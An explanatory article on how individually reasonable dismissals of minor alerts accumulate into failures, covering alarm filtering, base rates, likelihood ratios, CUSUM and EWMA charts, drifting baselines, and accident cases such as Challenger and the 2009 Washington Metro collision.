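# How dismissed minor alerts add up to system failure in automated and autonomous systems

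## What a minor anomaly is and why dismissing it is usually reasonable

An anomaly is a reading or event that departs from what a system's operators expect. For example, a sensor reading may briefly leave its usual range, a program may restart, or a car may brake for a shadow. Small anomalies are routine in automated and autonomous systems such as chemical plants, aircraft and metro trains, and more recently driverless cars and AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line). Most anomalies are harmless, and a plant that shut down for every one would rarely run.

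Before a number of serious accidents, however, the system had produced small anomalies for weeks or years. People or software had dismissed each one for a reason that seemed sound at the time, and nobody had counted them together. Accumulation is the growth of risk or evidence across anomalies that someone judged minor individually. Safety researchers have studied it since the 1970s, at first through inquiries into industrial and transport disasters.

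### A pump with a vibration sensor

Suppose a vibration sensor on a factory's cooling-water pump normally reads about 3 millimetres per second. The engineers have set a threshold of 7, the value a reading must pass before the system raises an alert or acts. One morning the reading jumps to 7.4, stays there for fifteen seconds and drops back. The jump is the anomaly. The message that appears in the control room is an alert, an automated system's notice about an anomaly. The operator sees that the trace has returned to normal and closes the message. This is a dismissal, a decision by software, a person or an organisation to take no further action on an anomaly.

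The operator has reasonable grounds for dismissing the alert. A bubble of air in the pipe or a passing forklift can disturb the sensor's reading for a few seconds. A bearing that is beginning to wear can do the same, and nobody can tell from a single alert which of these caused it.

Process plants also use the narrower term "alarm". The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes a widely used alarm standard. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A notice that needs no timely response is an alert but not an alarm.

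### Where dismissal happens

Software does much of the dismissing before any person sees a message. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford, 2019) describes a basic alarm as typically consisting of a trigger value plus an on-delay, an off-delay or a deadband. An on-delay holds the alert back until the reading has stayed past the threshold for a set time. With an on-delay of twenty seconds, the pump's fifteen-second jump would have produced no message. An off-delay keeps the message up for a while after the reading recovers. A deadband lets the message clear only when the reading has fallen some way below the threshold, perhaps to 6.5, so that a value hovering around 7 does not switch the message on and off repeatedly.

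These filters reduce nuisance alarms, which can impair operators' awareness of abnormal situations and their response to them. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) offers guidance on delays and deadbands partly for this reason. But a filtered alarm can stay off while the condition it stands for is true, as ISA notes in its definitions. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes more elaborate algorithms that change an alarm's settings depending on whether the equipment is starting up, running or stopped. A driverless car's software may likewise hold back its response to a detection that looks spurious.

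If the alert reaches a screen, a person can acknowledge and close it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) reports that people doing familiar work seldom analyse a situation afresh. They rely on practice and know-how to choose among familiar actions, and use only as much information as they need to tell those actions apart. An operator who has closed thirty vibration alerts on the same pump needs to know only that the reading has come back down to close the next one.

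An organisation can dismiss anomalies wholesale by reclassifying them. After the thirtieth alert, the factory's maintenance department might record that the pump runs rough on cold mornings and raise the threshold to 8. NASA did something similar on a much larger scale. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the official investigation, writes in *System Effects* that a few days after the accident the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam of about that size and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. The inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had already found that NASA's tracking system focused only on anomalies "outside the data base", so damage of a kind that engineers had seen before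 no longer stood out.

The stage at which an anomaly is dismissed affects what investigators can find later. A jump that software filters out never enters the alert log, although the raw reading may survive in the plant's data archive. When an operator closes an alert, the log records it. Reclassification changes the standard, so the same vibration no longer counts as an anomaly.

### Why a single dismissal is usually right

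Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks of a machine. This is the base rate, the fault's frequency before considering any alert. The detector raises an alert in 95% of the checks in which the fault is present. It also raises an alert in 2% of the checks in which the fault is absent, and these alerts are called false alarms. Over 100,000 checks, these rates give the following counts.

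| | Fault present | Machine sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alert | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alerts, 95 are true, or about 4.5%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Written out with the rates in place of the counts, it is

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045.

An operator who knows nothing except that one alert has appeared, and who dismisses it, is therefore right about 95% of the time. (That this figure resembles the detector's 95% catch rate is a coincidence.)

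Most alerts are false because sound machines outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. Even a detector that caught every fault would raise the share of true alerts only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 32%. The original detector would reach roughly the same share on an old machine in which the fault is present once in 100 checks. Dismissing alerts can therefore make sense when a machine is new and stop making sense as it ages, even if the alerts don't change.

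The alert is still useful. It raises the probability of a fault about 45-fold, from 0.1% to 4.5%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 1 in 20,000. Looking into every alert means about 22 investigations for each real fault, which is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than 22 times as much as an investigation (assuming that the investigation would find the fault in time). Dismissing the alert may well be reasonable for a pump with a spare, but not for the only pump that cools a reactor.

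The reasoning also applies only to a single alert. An operator who repeats it for every alert will dismiss all 2,093 and miss all 95 faults that the detector caught. It also may not hold for the tenth alert in a month from the same pump, because several alerts from one machine can be stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone.

### How minor anomalies add up

The simplest form of accumulation is one fault that produces repeated weak signs. The bearing in the pump wears, the vibration passes the threshold a little more often, and each alert looks like the last. The signs can also accumulate without the fault getting worse. Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in. The joint's design had been weak from the start, and evidence of the weakness grew as engineers found eroded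 O-rings after earlier flights.

Small faults of different kinds can also combine to create danger, so a count of any one kind of alert may show nothing unusual. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. In his diagram of the accident, a shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads and the operator carried excess passengers, all of which reduced the ship's stability. Separately, time pressure, a transfer to a different port and the design of the berth there had changed the docking procedure. The people who made these decisions worked in separate departments and organisations, and none of them could see the whole situation.

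Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied nuclear plants, ships and chemical works, wrote that most accidents in risky systems stemmed from one major failure that could have been prevented. A "substantial minority" came from two or more small failures that interacted in a way no one expected. *Barry Turner*, a scholarly retrospective on another pioneer of the field, reprints the passage.

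Small errors can also add up arithmetically. A driverless warehouse cart might track its position by counting wheel turns. If one wheel has worn slightly, the cart's estimate might be a centimetre too long for every ten metres it travels. The error over any ten metres is too small to cross a sensible alert threshold, but after five kilometres the estimate is wrong by five metres. The total is this large because all the errors are in the same direction. If each of the 500 one-centimetre errors were randomly too long or too short, most would cancel and the typical total would be about 22 centimetres.

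Accumulation differs from an alarm flood, in which an accident already under way sets off alerts faster than anyone can handle them. The safety consultancy exida gives ten or more alarms in ten minutes as an example. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* explains that operators in a flood cannot pick out the important alarms from the duplicates. They need fewer messages. The pump operator's alerts instead arrive weeks apart, perhaps on different shifts, which leaves plenty of time to deal with each one and forget it.

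Some failures raise no alert at all, either because no sensor covers the part that breaks or because the detector misses the fault, as it does five times in the table above. The cart is almost such a case, since no single error triggers an alert. But the cart could check its estimate against a marker on the floor, and software could add up the differences. Where no measurement exists, software has nothing to add up, and the system needs a new sensor.

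### Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen

The idea that disasters build up through overlooked events goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found a common sequence. It starts with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and the precautions that go with them. An incubation period follows, in which events at odds with those beliefs pile up unnoticed until a precipitating event exposes them. Turner gave several reasons why nobody notices. An organisation may be busy with a smaller problem that hides a larger one, or may disregard complaints because they come from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations, precautions go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. His definition, quoted in *Barry Turner*, limits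 incubation to events that people fail to perceive or misperceive.

Vaughan's work on Challenger is hard to fit inside that boundary, because people at NASA knew about the anomalies. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described the normalization of deviance, a process in which a group comes to accept a repeated departure from the standard. Vaughan later identified three patterns in the information that made each step seem sensible. Signals were mixed when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Signals were weak when damage exceeded the accepted limits in circumstances so unusual that a repeat looked unlikely. Eventually signals became routine, and engineers took the regularity of the damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every such flight was a near miss, an event that could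 have caused harm but did not, yet each safe return was treated as a reason to launch again. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss.

These engineers generally took danger seriously. NASA stopped flights to repair other defects that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. The O-rings and the foam were ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and the schedule left little time to analyse them fully. Senior reviewers did not correct the engineers' judgement because they depended on the engineers for information, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. NASA's four-tier formal review before each launch passed the engineers' conclusion upwards and ratified it.

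Rasmussen focused more on the pressures that shape everyday work than on signals. He described work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Management pushes away from economic failure and workers drift away from excessive effort, so both tend to move work towards the safety boundary. Backup protections hide this movement, because when a plant has several defences against the same accident, breaching one has no immediate visible effect. The safety margin left to one person also depends on how much of it people elsewhere have already used. On this view, the last mistake before an accident explains little, because something else would very likely have triggered the accident later. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated this process on a computer and reproduced the drift, which is some evidence that the account is coherent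 but cannot establish how often real organisations behave this way.

In a failure of Turner's type, the night shift, the maintenance contractor and the sensor's supplier each know something about the pump's vibration, but nobody puts the pieces together. In Vaughan's type, everyone knows that the pump trips its sensor, and the reasons for accepting this are on file. In Rasmussen's type, nobody has to misjudge an alert. The factory stretches the maintenance interval to save money, lends the spare pump to another line and skips a slow step at start-up, and all goes well because the other precautions hold.

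Pooling information would help the first factory, but the second already has the information and needs someone with the independence and authority to reconsider past decisions. After Columbia, NASA set up a centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had already cleared as safe, and Vaughan asked whether it would have enough authority to overturn long-settled judgements. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. He expected that if organisations only widened safety margins, people would adapt and use up the extra margin.

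These accounts have drawn objections. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) argues that the idea of drift judges what people did against a supposedly optimal decision set in advance, and it criticizes the theories behind the idea, including Turner's, for their simplifications. Perrow, also quoted in *Barry Turner*, objects that accident investigations look only at systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. His objection is the more damaging one for anyone who wants to predict failures. If about 95% of single alerts are false, a great many pumps should have long records of dismissed alerts and nothing wrong with them, and accident investigations will not cover those pumps.

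## What is lost when each alert is judged alone: the mathematics

A pump with a long record of dismissed alerts may be wearing out, or it may just have an oversensitive sensor. The record can help distinguish the two, but only if someone reads it as a whole. Probability theory has a rule for doing this. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, statisticians and engineers working on quality control developed simple charts for judging readings as they arrive, and some of these charts apply the rule.

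### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an alert indicates a fault. It is the probability of the alert when the fault is present, divided by its probability when the fault is absent. The detector in the earlier table raises an alert in 95% of checks with the fault and 2% of checks without it, so the alert's likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5.

The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability that the fault is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

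odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 999. One alert raises them to 47.5 to 999, which is the 4.5% probability found earlier. A second alert multiplies the odds by 47.5 again and raises the probability to 69%. This assumes that the alerts are independent once we know whether the machine is faulty, so that a first alert doesn't change the probability of a second.

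Most minor alerts are far weaker than this. Suppose that each one only doubles the odds.

| Independent alerts | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |

An operator who judges each alert alone starts from 1 to 999 every time and gets 0.2% every time. By that calculation all ten dismissals are sound, yet after the tenth alert the machine is as likely to be faulty as not. The mistake is in the starting point, because by the time the tenth alert arrives the first nine have already moved the odds to 512 to 999. (Whether people revise their beliefs in this way is a question for experiments.)

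### Quiet checks and noisy sensors

The 50% figure is correct only if the ten alerts are all the evidence there is. Normally, some checks also produce no alert, and these are evidence against a fault. Suppose the detector raises an alert in 20% of checks on a worn bearing and 10% of checks on a sound one. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 2, as in the table. A check with no alert has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so it lowers the odds of a fault by about 11%, and it takes about six such checks to cancel one alert.

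| Ten alerts out of | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 1,024 | 51% |
| 20 checks | 315 | 24% |
| 50 checks | 9.2 | 0.9% |
| 100 checks | 0.026 | 0.003% |

A sound bearing produces ten alerts in 100 checks on average, so this record is good evidence that nothing is wrong. If a maintenance log lists the alerts but not the number of checks, a reader can't tell the top row from the bottom one. With this detector, the evidence starts to favour a fault when more than about one check in seven produces an alert.

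When alerts depend on one another, even a long record of them can also be weak evidence. If a loose cable trips the pump's sensor regardless of the bearing's condition, then after the first alert, each further one is equally likely whether the bearing is worn or sound. Each further alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten alerts are no stronger evidence than one. In general, each alert's ratio has to be calculated given the alerts that came before it. If the first alert doubles the odds and each later one multiplies them by only 1.2, ten alerts give a probability of about 1%, instead of the 50% they would give if each doubled the odds.

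An unbroken run of alerts may come from a faulty sensor rather than a faulty machine. Suppose one sensor in 100 has a loose cable, and a loose sensor raises an alert in 90% of checks. It would then raise ten alerts in ten checks about 35% of the time, whereas a working sensor on a worn bearing would do so about once in ten million times. An operator who sees ten alerts in a row and concludes that only the sensor is at fault is almost certainly right, and the probability of a worn bearing goes back to about 0.1%. But the pump now has no working vibration monitor, so the cable still needs fixing. Until then, a reading from a separate instrument, such as a thermometer on the bearing, is better evidence of the bearing's condition than any number of further vibration alerts.

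### The fixed threshold

The simplest way to monitor a stream of readings is to compare each one with a fixed threshold. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, introduced the control chart for this purpose in 1924 (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*). A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the normal mean and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. The standard deviation, written σ or "sigma", is the typical scatter of the readings around their mean. If the pump's threshold of 7 millimetres per second is three standard deviations above its normal level of 3, one standard deviation is about 1.33.

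*What are Control Charts?*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the false alarm rate for these limits. If a process is sound and its readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a reading falls above the upper limit with probability 0.00135 and outside either limit with probability 0.0027, which is about one false alarm in 370 readings. NIST calls the usual standard of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to whoever bears the cost of searching for faults that aren't there.

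The figure also depends on the shape of the distribution, which is lopsided for counts of rare events. In an example from NIST, a count that averages 0.8 exceeds its three-sigma limit by chance with probability 0.009, compared with the usual figure of roughly 0.001. An engineer who charts weekly alert counts should therefore expect many more false alarms than the standard tables suggest.

A fixed threshold is good at catching sudden, large changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, cites a proof that for a given limit on false alarms, the Shewhart chart, which checks each reading against fixed limits, has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. But the chart uses only the latest reading, which the review calls "information loss". In an example from NIST, 25 readings in a row fall above the centre line and the next five fall below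 it. The pattern clearly shows that something is wrong, but the chart misses it because every reading is inside the limits.

Suppose the pump's mean vibration rises by one standard deviation and stays there. A reading now passes the upper threshold with probability 2.3% instead of 0.135%, so each alert has a likelihood ratio of about 17. An alert is therefore strong evidence of the rise, but only about one reading in 44 produces one. Statisticians measure the evidence in a reading by the average logarithm of its likelihood ratio. By that measure, a complete record of which readings raised an alert contains only about 9% of the evidence in the readings themselves.

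If software instead recorded every reading more than one standard deviation above the mean, the record would keep about 63% of the evidence. A healthy pump produces such a reading 16% of the time, which is too often for an alert, but software can count these readings silently. This is also a reason to calculate a running total from the raw readings rather than the alert log, since filters like the on-delay described earlier have already removed much of the evidence from the log.

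### From Wald's test to Page's running total

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which combines evidence as it arrives. After each observation, the tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far, or equivalently adds their logarithms. The tester concludes that the fault is present if the product rises above an upper limit, and absent if it falls below a lower limit. Otherwise, the tester takes another observation.

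The tester sets the limits by choosing which error rates to accept. If α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β that of missing a real fault, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower limit β ÷ (1 − α). With α at 1% and β at 5%, the limits are 95 and about 0.05. For the detector whose alerts double the odds and whose quiet checks multiply them by 0.89, seven alerts in a row would establish a fault and 26 quiet checks in a row would rule it out.

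Wald's test assumes that the machine was either faulty or sound the whole time. This suits a batch of shells awaiting inspection, but a pump can be sound for a year and then start to wear. Suppose a technician ignored the lower limit and kept the total running through a year of daily checks on a sound pump. The total would fall so low that, if the bearing then began to wear, it would take about 300 more days on average to return to its starting value.

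The British statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 by never letting the total fall below zero. His method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above the normal mean, and S(t) is the running total. The method subtracts an allowance, k, at every step so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up. It raises an alert when S passes a limit, often 5. A second total with the signs reversed detects decreases in the mean.

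Engineers generally set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. With this choice, CUSUM adds up the same quantity as Wald's test. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a shift of δ standard deviations is δ × (x − δ/2). When δ is 1, this is x − 0.5, which is what CUSUM adds at each step when k = 0.5. A total of 5 therefore means that the readings since the total was last at zero are about 148 times as likely with a fault as without one.

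The following table shows the results of running CUSUM on two patterns. In one, every pump reading is 1.2 standard deviations above normal, or about 4.6 millimetres per second. In the other, the reading jumps once to 7.4 millimetres per second, 3.3 standard deviations above normal, and then returns exactly to normal.

| Reading | Total, steady readings of 1.2 | Total, one jump to 3.3 and then 0 |
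|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 0 |

The steady readings never come near the fixed threshold of 3, but their CUSUM total passes 5 at the eighth reading. The single jump crosses the fixed threshold, but CUSUM raises no alert, and its total is back to zero by the seventh reading. Raising no alert is right if the jump was caused by a passing forklift. Two such jumps in a row would take the total to 5.6 and raise an alert.

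*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a more realistic case, in which the readings are scattered. It uses 15 simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5. The mean starts at its normal value of 50 and rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. Every reading stays within the three-sigma limits of 35 and 65. CUSUM raises an alert at the twelfth reading, five after the change, and estimates the new mean at 55.2, a little below the true value.

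### Roberts's weighted average

S. W. Roberts proposed another way to use past readings in 1959. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is

Z(t) = λ × x(t) + (1 − λ) × Z(t−1)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, the latest reading makes up 25% of the average, the one before it 19% and the one before that 14%. A reading from ten steps earlier still contributes 1.4%. If λ is 1, only the latest reading counts and the method becomes a Shewhart chart.

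Averaging smooths out scatter, so the limits can be much tighter. Lucas and Saccucci use λ = 0.25 with limits at 1.134 standard deviations. The pump that always reads 1.2 would exceed this limit at the eleventh reading. In their example, the mean of a simulated process rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth reading, and EWMA and CUSUM both raise an alert at the sixteenth. A Shewhart chart tuned to the same false alarm rate raises none in the 19 readings.

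Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between EWMA and CUSUM over a wide range of settings, and they advise a plant that already uses one to stay with it. EWMA can be slower if its weighted average is near the lower limit when the process mean starts to rise. In that unlikely worst case, one of their EWMA settings takes about 13 readings instead of the usual 10 to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

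### How long each method takes

The standard measure for comparing these methods is the average run length, the average number of readings before a method raises an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The textbook chapter gives average run lengths for a three-sigma threshold, for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, and for EWMA with a weight of 0.2.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma threshold | CUSUM | EWMA |
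|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the fixed threshold and gives fewer false alarms. The fixed threshold is faster only for large shifts, and then by less than one reading. Many engineers run both together. Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding an outer threshold at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations to an EWMA, which catches sudden jumps without many extra false alarms.

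Some plants try to get the same benefit by adding pattern rules to a Shewhart chart, such as an alert for seven readings in a row on the same side of the centre line. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that these rules make false alarms much more frequent. In its example, the seven-reading rule would also have reacted two readings later than CUSUM did. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examined several methods that add pattern rules to CUSUM or EWMA and found that a plain CUSUM or EWMA with suitable settings detected changes sooner.

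*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied a variant of CUSUM to real records of how long escalators ran between faults and how long the repairs took. Its running total had passed 5.5 by the sixteenth observation, enough to raise an alert even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A Shewhart chart detected nothing, even when set to allow one false alarm in 50. Nobody knows exactly when a change began in real records, so this result shows a difference in sensitivity more clearly than a difference in accuracy.

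A run length is a number of readings, so the time it represents depends on how often the sensor reports. An average of 465 readings is more than a year if the pump reports daily, but less than eight hours if it reports every minute. Lucas and Saccucci show that run lengths without a fault vary widely around their average, with nearly the same distribution as the wait for a rare random event. A method with an average of 465 therefore has about a 19% chance of giving a false alarm within its first 100 readings.

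Raising CUSUM's limit reduces false alarms much more than it delays detection. By a standard approximation from the statistician David Siegmund, raising the limit from 5 to 8 lengthens the average gap between false alarms from about 465 readings to about 9,600. The time to detect a shift of one standard deviation grows from about 10 readings to 16.

Operators also have to decide what to reset the total to after someone has investigated and restarted the machine. Setting it to zero assumes that the repair worked. The textbook chapter describes Lucas and Crosier's 1982 proposal to set the total to half the limit instead. If the fault is still there, CUSUM then catches a shift of one standard deviation in 6.4 readings on average instead of 10.4, while the average number of readings before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

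### Many streams

All these figures are for a single stream of readings, but a plant or a fleet of vehicles may have thousands. With three-sigma thresholds, each reading has a 0.0027 chance of causing a false alarm, so 1,000 independent streams produce an average of 2.7 false alarms per step. If each stream is read once a minute, that is nearly 3,900 a day, and operators will soon learn to dismiss them. CUSUM with a limit of 5 is only slightly better, averaging about 2.1 false alarms per step.

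Raising the limits fixes this, but it delays detection far more with a fixed threshold than with CUSUM. Cutting false alarms across the 1,000 streams to roughly one a day means raising the fixed threshold from three standard deviations to about five. A stream whose mean has risen by one standard deviation would then take about 31,600 readings, or 22 days, to raise an alert. CUSUM needs a limit of about 13, again by Siegmund's approximation, and would catch the same shift in about 26 readings. Both figures assume that the readings follow a normal distribution even far out in its tails. Few plants have enough data to check this, and an AI agent's logs may follow a very different distribution.

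Having many streams can also help. Suppose a bad batch of bearings raises the vibration of 100 pumps by 0.3 standard deviations each. No single pump's chart is likely to show the increase soon. But the average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the standard deviation of one reading, so the fleet's average is three of its own standard deviations too high. Someone has to calculate that average, and a person who looks after a single pump has no reason to.

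### Correlated readings

The standard tables also assume that successive readings are independent, but a pump that runs slightly rough at noon will probably still run slightly rough a minute later. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5 and fades geometrically as they get further apart, the total of a long run of readings has about 1.7 times the scatter it would have with independent readings. These slow, harmless swings can set off a CUSUM alarm just as a real shift in the mean would. By a rough calculation, false alarms then come every few dozen readings on average, instead of every 465.

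Positive correlation between neighbouring readings affects a fixed threshold less, provided that the engineer has measured the standard deviation properly. A common shortcut estimates the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring readings, but correlation shrinks those differences and makes the estimate too low. With a correlation of 0.5, limits that the engineer believes are at three standard deviations are really at about 2.1, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.27% to about 3.4% per reading.

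Engineers can take readings further apart, but this delays detection. They can instead predict each reading from the previous ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, which requires a good model of how a healthy machine behaves.

### A baseline that moves

CUSUM and EWMA both measure readings against a normal mean. Many monitoring systems re-estimate this mean as they go, often with Roberts's formula. In the form J. S. Hunter suggested in 1986, which Lucas and Saccucci give, the new average is the old average plus a fraction of the gap between the latest reading and the old average. Comparing this average with a fixed target is a good way to reveal slow drift. But if the system uses the average as the target, the target moves with the readings and hides the drift.

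Suppose the weight is 0.05 and the pump's vibration rises by 0.05 standard deviations at every step. At each step the baseline closes 5% of the gap between itself and the reading, while the drift adds 0.05:

next gap = 0.95 × gap + 0.05

The gap grows until these two effects balance, at 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1 standard deviation. It reaches nine-tenths of that value in about 45 steps and then levels off. After 1,000 steps the vibration has risen by 50 standard deviations, from 3 millimetres per second to about 70, which would wreck almost any pump. The monitoring system still reports readings about one standard deviation above normal.

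With ordinary scatter added, a three-sigma threshold would raise an alert about once in 44 readings throughout. The log would show minor alerts at a steady rate, much as it would for a pump with a slightly noisy sensor.

CUSUM applied to the gap would catch this drift, because a gap of 1 adds about 0.5 to the total at every step. It would not reliably catch a drift one-tenth as fast. The gap would settle at 0.1, well below the allowance of 0.5, and alerts would come about every 350 readings, compared with every 465 with no drift. Even at this slower rate, the vibration rises by 5 standard deviations in 1,000 steps.

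To catch such drift, engineers can also compare readings with a fixed reference, such as the pump's vibration when it was new. Against that reference, even the slower drift takes the mean past the three-sigma threshold after 600 steps, and CUSUM would normally raise an alert long before then. But engineers let the baseline move because pumps vibrate differently in cold weather or under a new load, and a fixed reference would raise an alert for every such change. Someone would then have to decide which changes are harmless, as the maintenance department did when it raised the threshold from 7 to 8.

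## Accident investigations: a metro, a reactor, an airliner and a submersible

The calculations above assume that someone has already decided which readings to add together. Before the failures in this section, most of the signals were in separate logs, and someone had a reason for dismissing each one. Investigators compared the records only afterwards. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant case was a near miss rather than a failure, because workers found the damage before anything broke.

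### Washington Metro, 2009

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a train on the Washington Metro's Red Line ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The moving train was under automatic control, and the system was still commanding a speed of 55 miles per hour when it hit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains how the system failed to detect the stopped train.

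The metro divides its track into blocks, each with its own electrical circuit. A transmitter at one end sends an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, it energises a relay, and the control system treats the block as vacant. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay loses power and the system treats the block as occupied. The designers intended a broken circuit to have the same effect, so that a fault would stop trains unnecessarily rather than let them collide.

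The circuit at the site of the collision, B2-304, failed the other way. An amplifier in its transmitter produced unwanted pulses, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack rather than the rails, and they resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised, so the block read as vacant with a train standing on it. In tests after the accident, the oscillation hid a train when the transmitter was set to 55% power, but not at 30% or 60%.

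The trouble with B2-304 began on 12 December 2007, when technicians replaced the part that connects its receiver to the rails. About five hours later the circuit started "bobbing", the metro's word for flipping between vacant and occupied when no train is there. Maintenance staff opened a work order in February 2008 and closed it in September without recording what they had done, but the bobbing continued. At this stage the circuit sometimes reported trains that weren't there, but it still detected real ones, so its errors were safe.

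On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced the matching part at the transmitter end. They had to raise the power from 30% to 55% before the relay would respond, and the circuit kept bobbing. Their supervisor told them to watch two trains go through before leaving. The crew leader later said that they had noticed no problem with either, but the recorded data indicate that the circuit failed to detect the first. She reported the bobbing by telephone, the crew went off duty, and the maintenance control desk opened a work order at 6:50 a.m.

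Nobody acted on the work order. Senior maintenance managers reviewed a list of incident tickets, and this work order had no ticket attached. Later that day or the next (the NTSB gives both dates), a second crew arrived for a routine inspection without knowing about the work order. They tested the circuit by placing a shunt, an electrical link laid across the rails to imitate a train's wheels, near the transmitter, and the circuit detected it. The bobbing stopped while they were looking into it, so they didn't report it. Investigators later found that the circuit detected a shunt near the transmitter but not in the middle of the block.

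Maintenance staff completed 48 other work orders between 17 and 22 June, most of them for problems that kept controllers from setting train routes. A supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains."

During those five days, B2-304 failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. The control system sends speed commands only to a block that reads as occupied, so each undetected train received none, and its speed display dropped to zero. Each train slowed and coasted into the next block, where the system detected it again. Train operators were used to losing their speed commands briefly, and none reported it. On 22 June, a train that had already slowed to about 25 miles per hour in heavy traffic stopped with its whole length inside the block. The system treated the track as clear and sent the train behind it a command to accelerate.

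The control centre's software did raise alarms about B2-304. Across the whole metro, it raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed to read occupied when no train was there and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to read vacant when one was, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. The metro had classed both kinds as minor because bobbing circuits set off so many of them. If a controller did not acknowledge a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. A coloured icon stayed on the controller's map only until the circuit next appeared to be working.

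The NTSB considered whether controllers could have prevented the collision by acting on these alarms, and concluded that they "could not have been expected to be aware of the impending collision". The number of alarms would have thoroughly desensitised them, and the self-clearing icons hid how bad a circuit was. It was also unclear what the metro required controllers to do about such an alarm.

Counting the alarms for each circuit would have identified the 100 or so of the metro's 3,000 circuits that produced most of them. These circuits averaged at least 40 alarms a week each, compared with fewer than 1.4 for the rest. But the change in B2-304 on 17 June, when a circuit that had been reporting nonexistent trains began failing to detect real ones, could easily have gone unnoticed in such a count, because the chronic circuits already produced both kinds of alarm under the same label.

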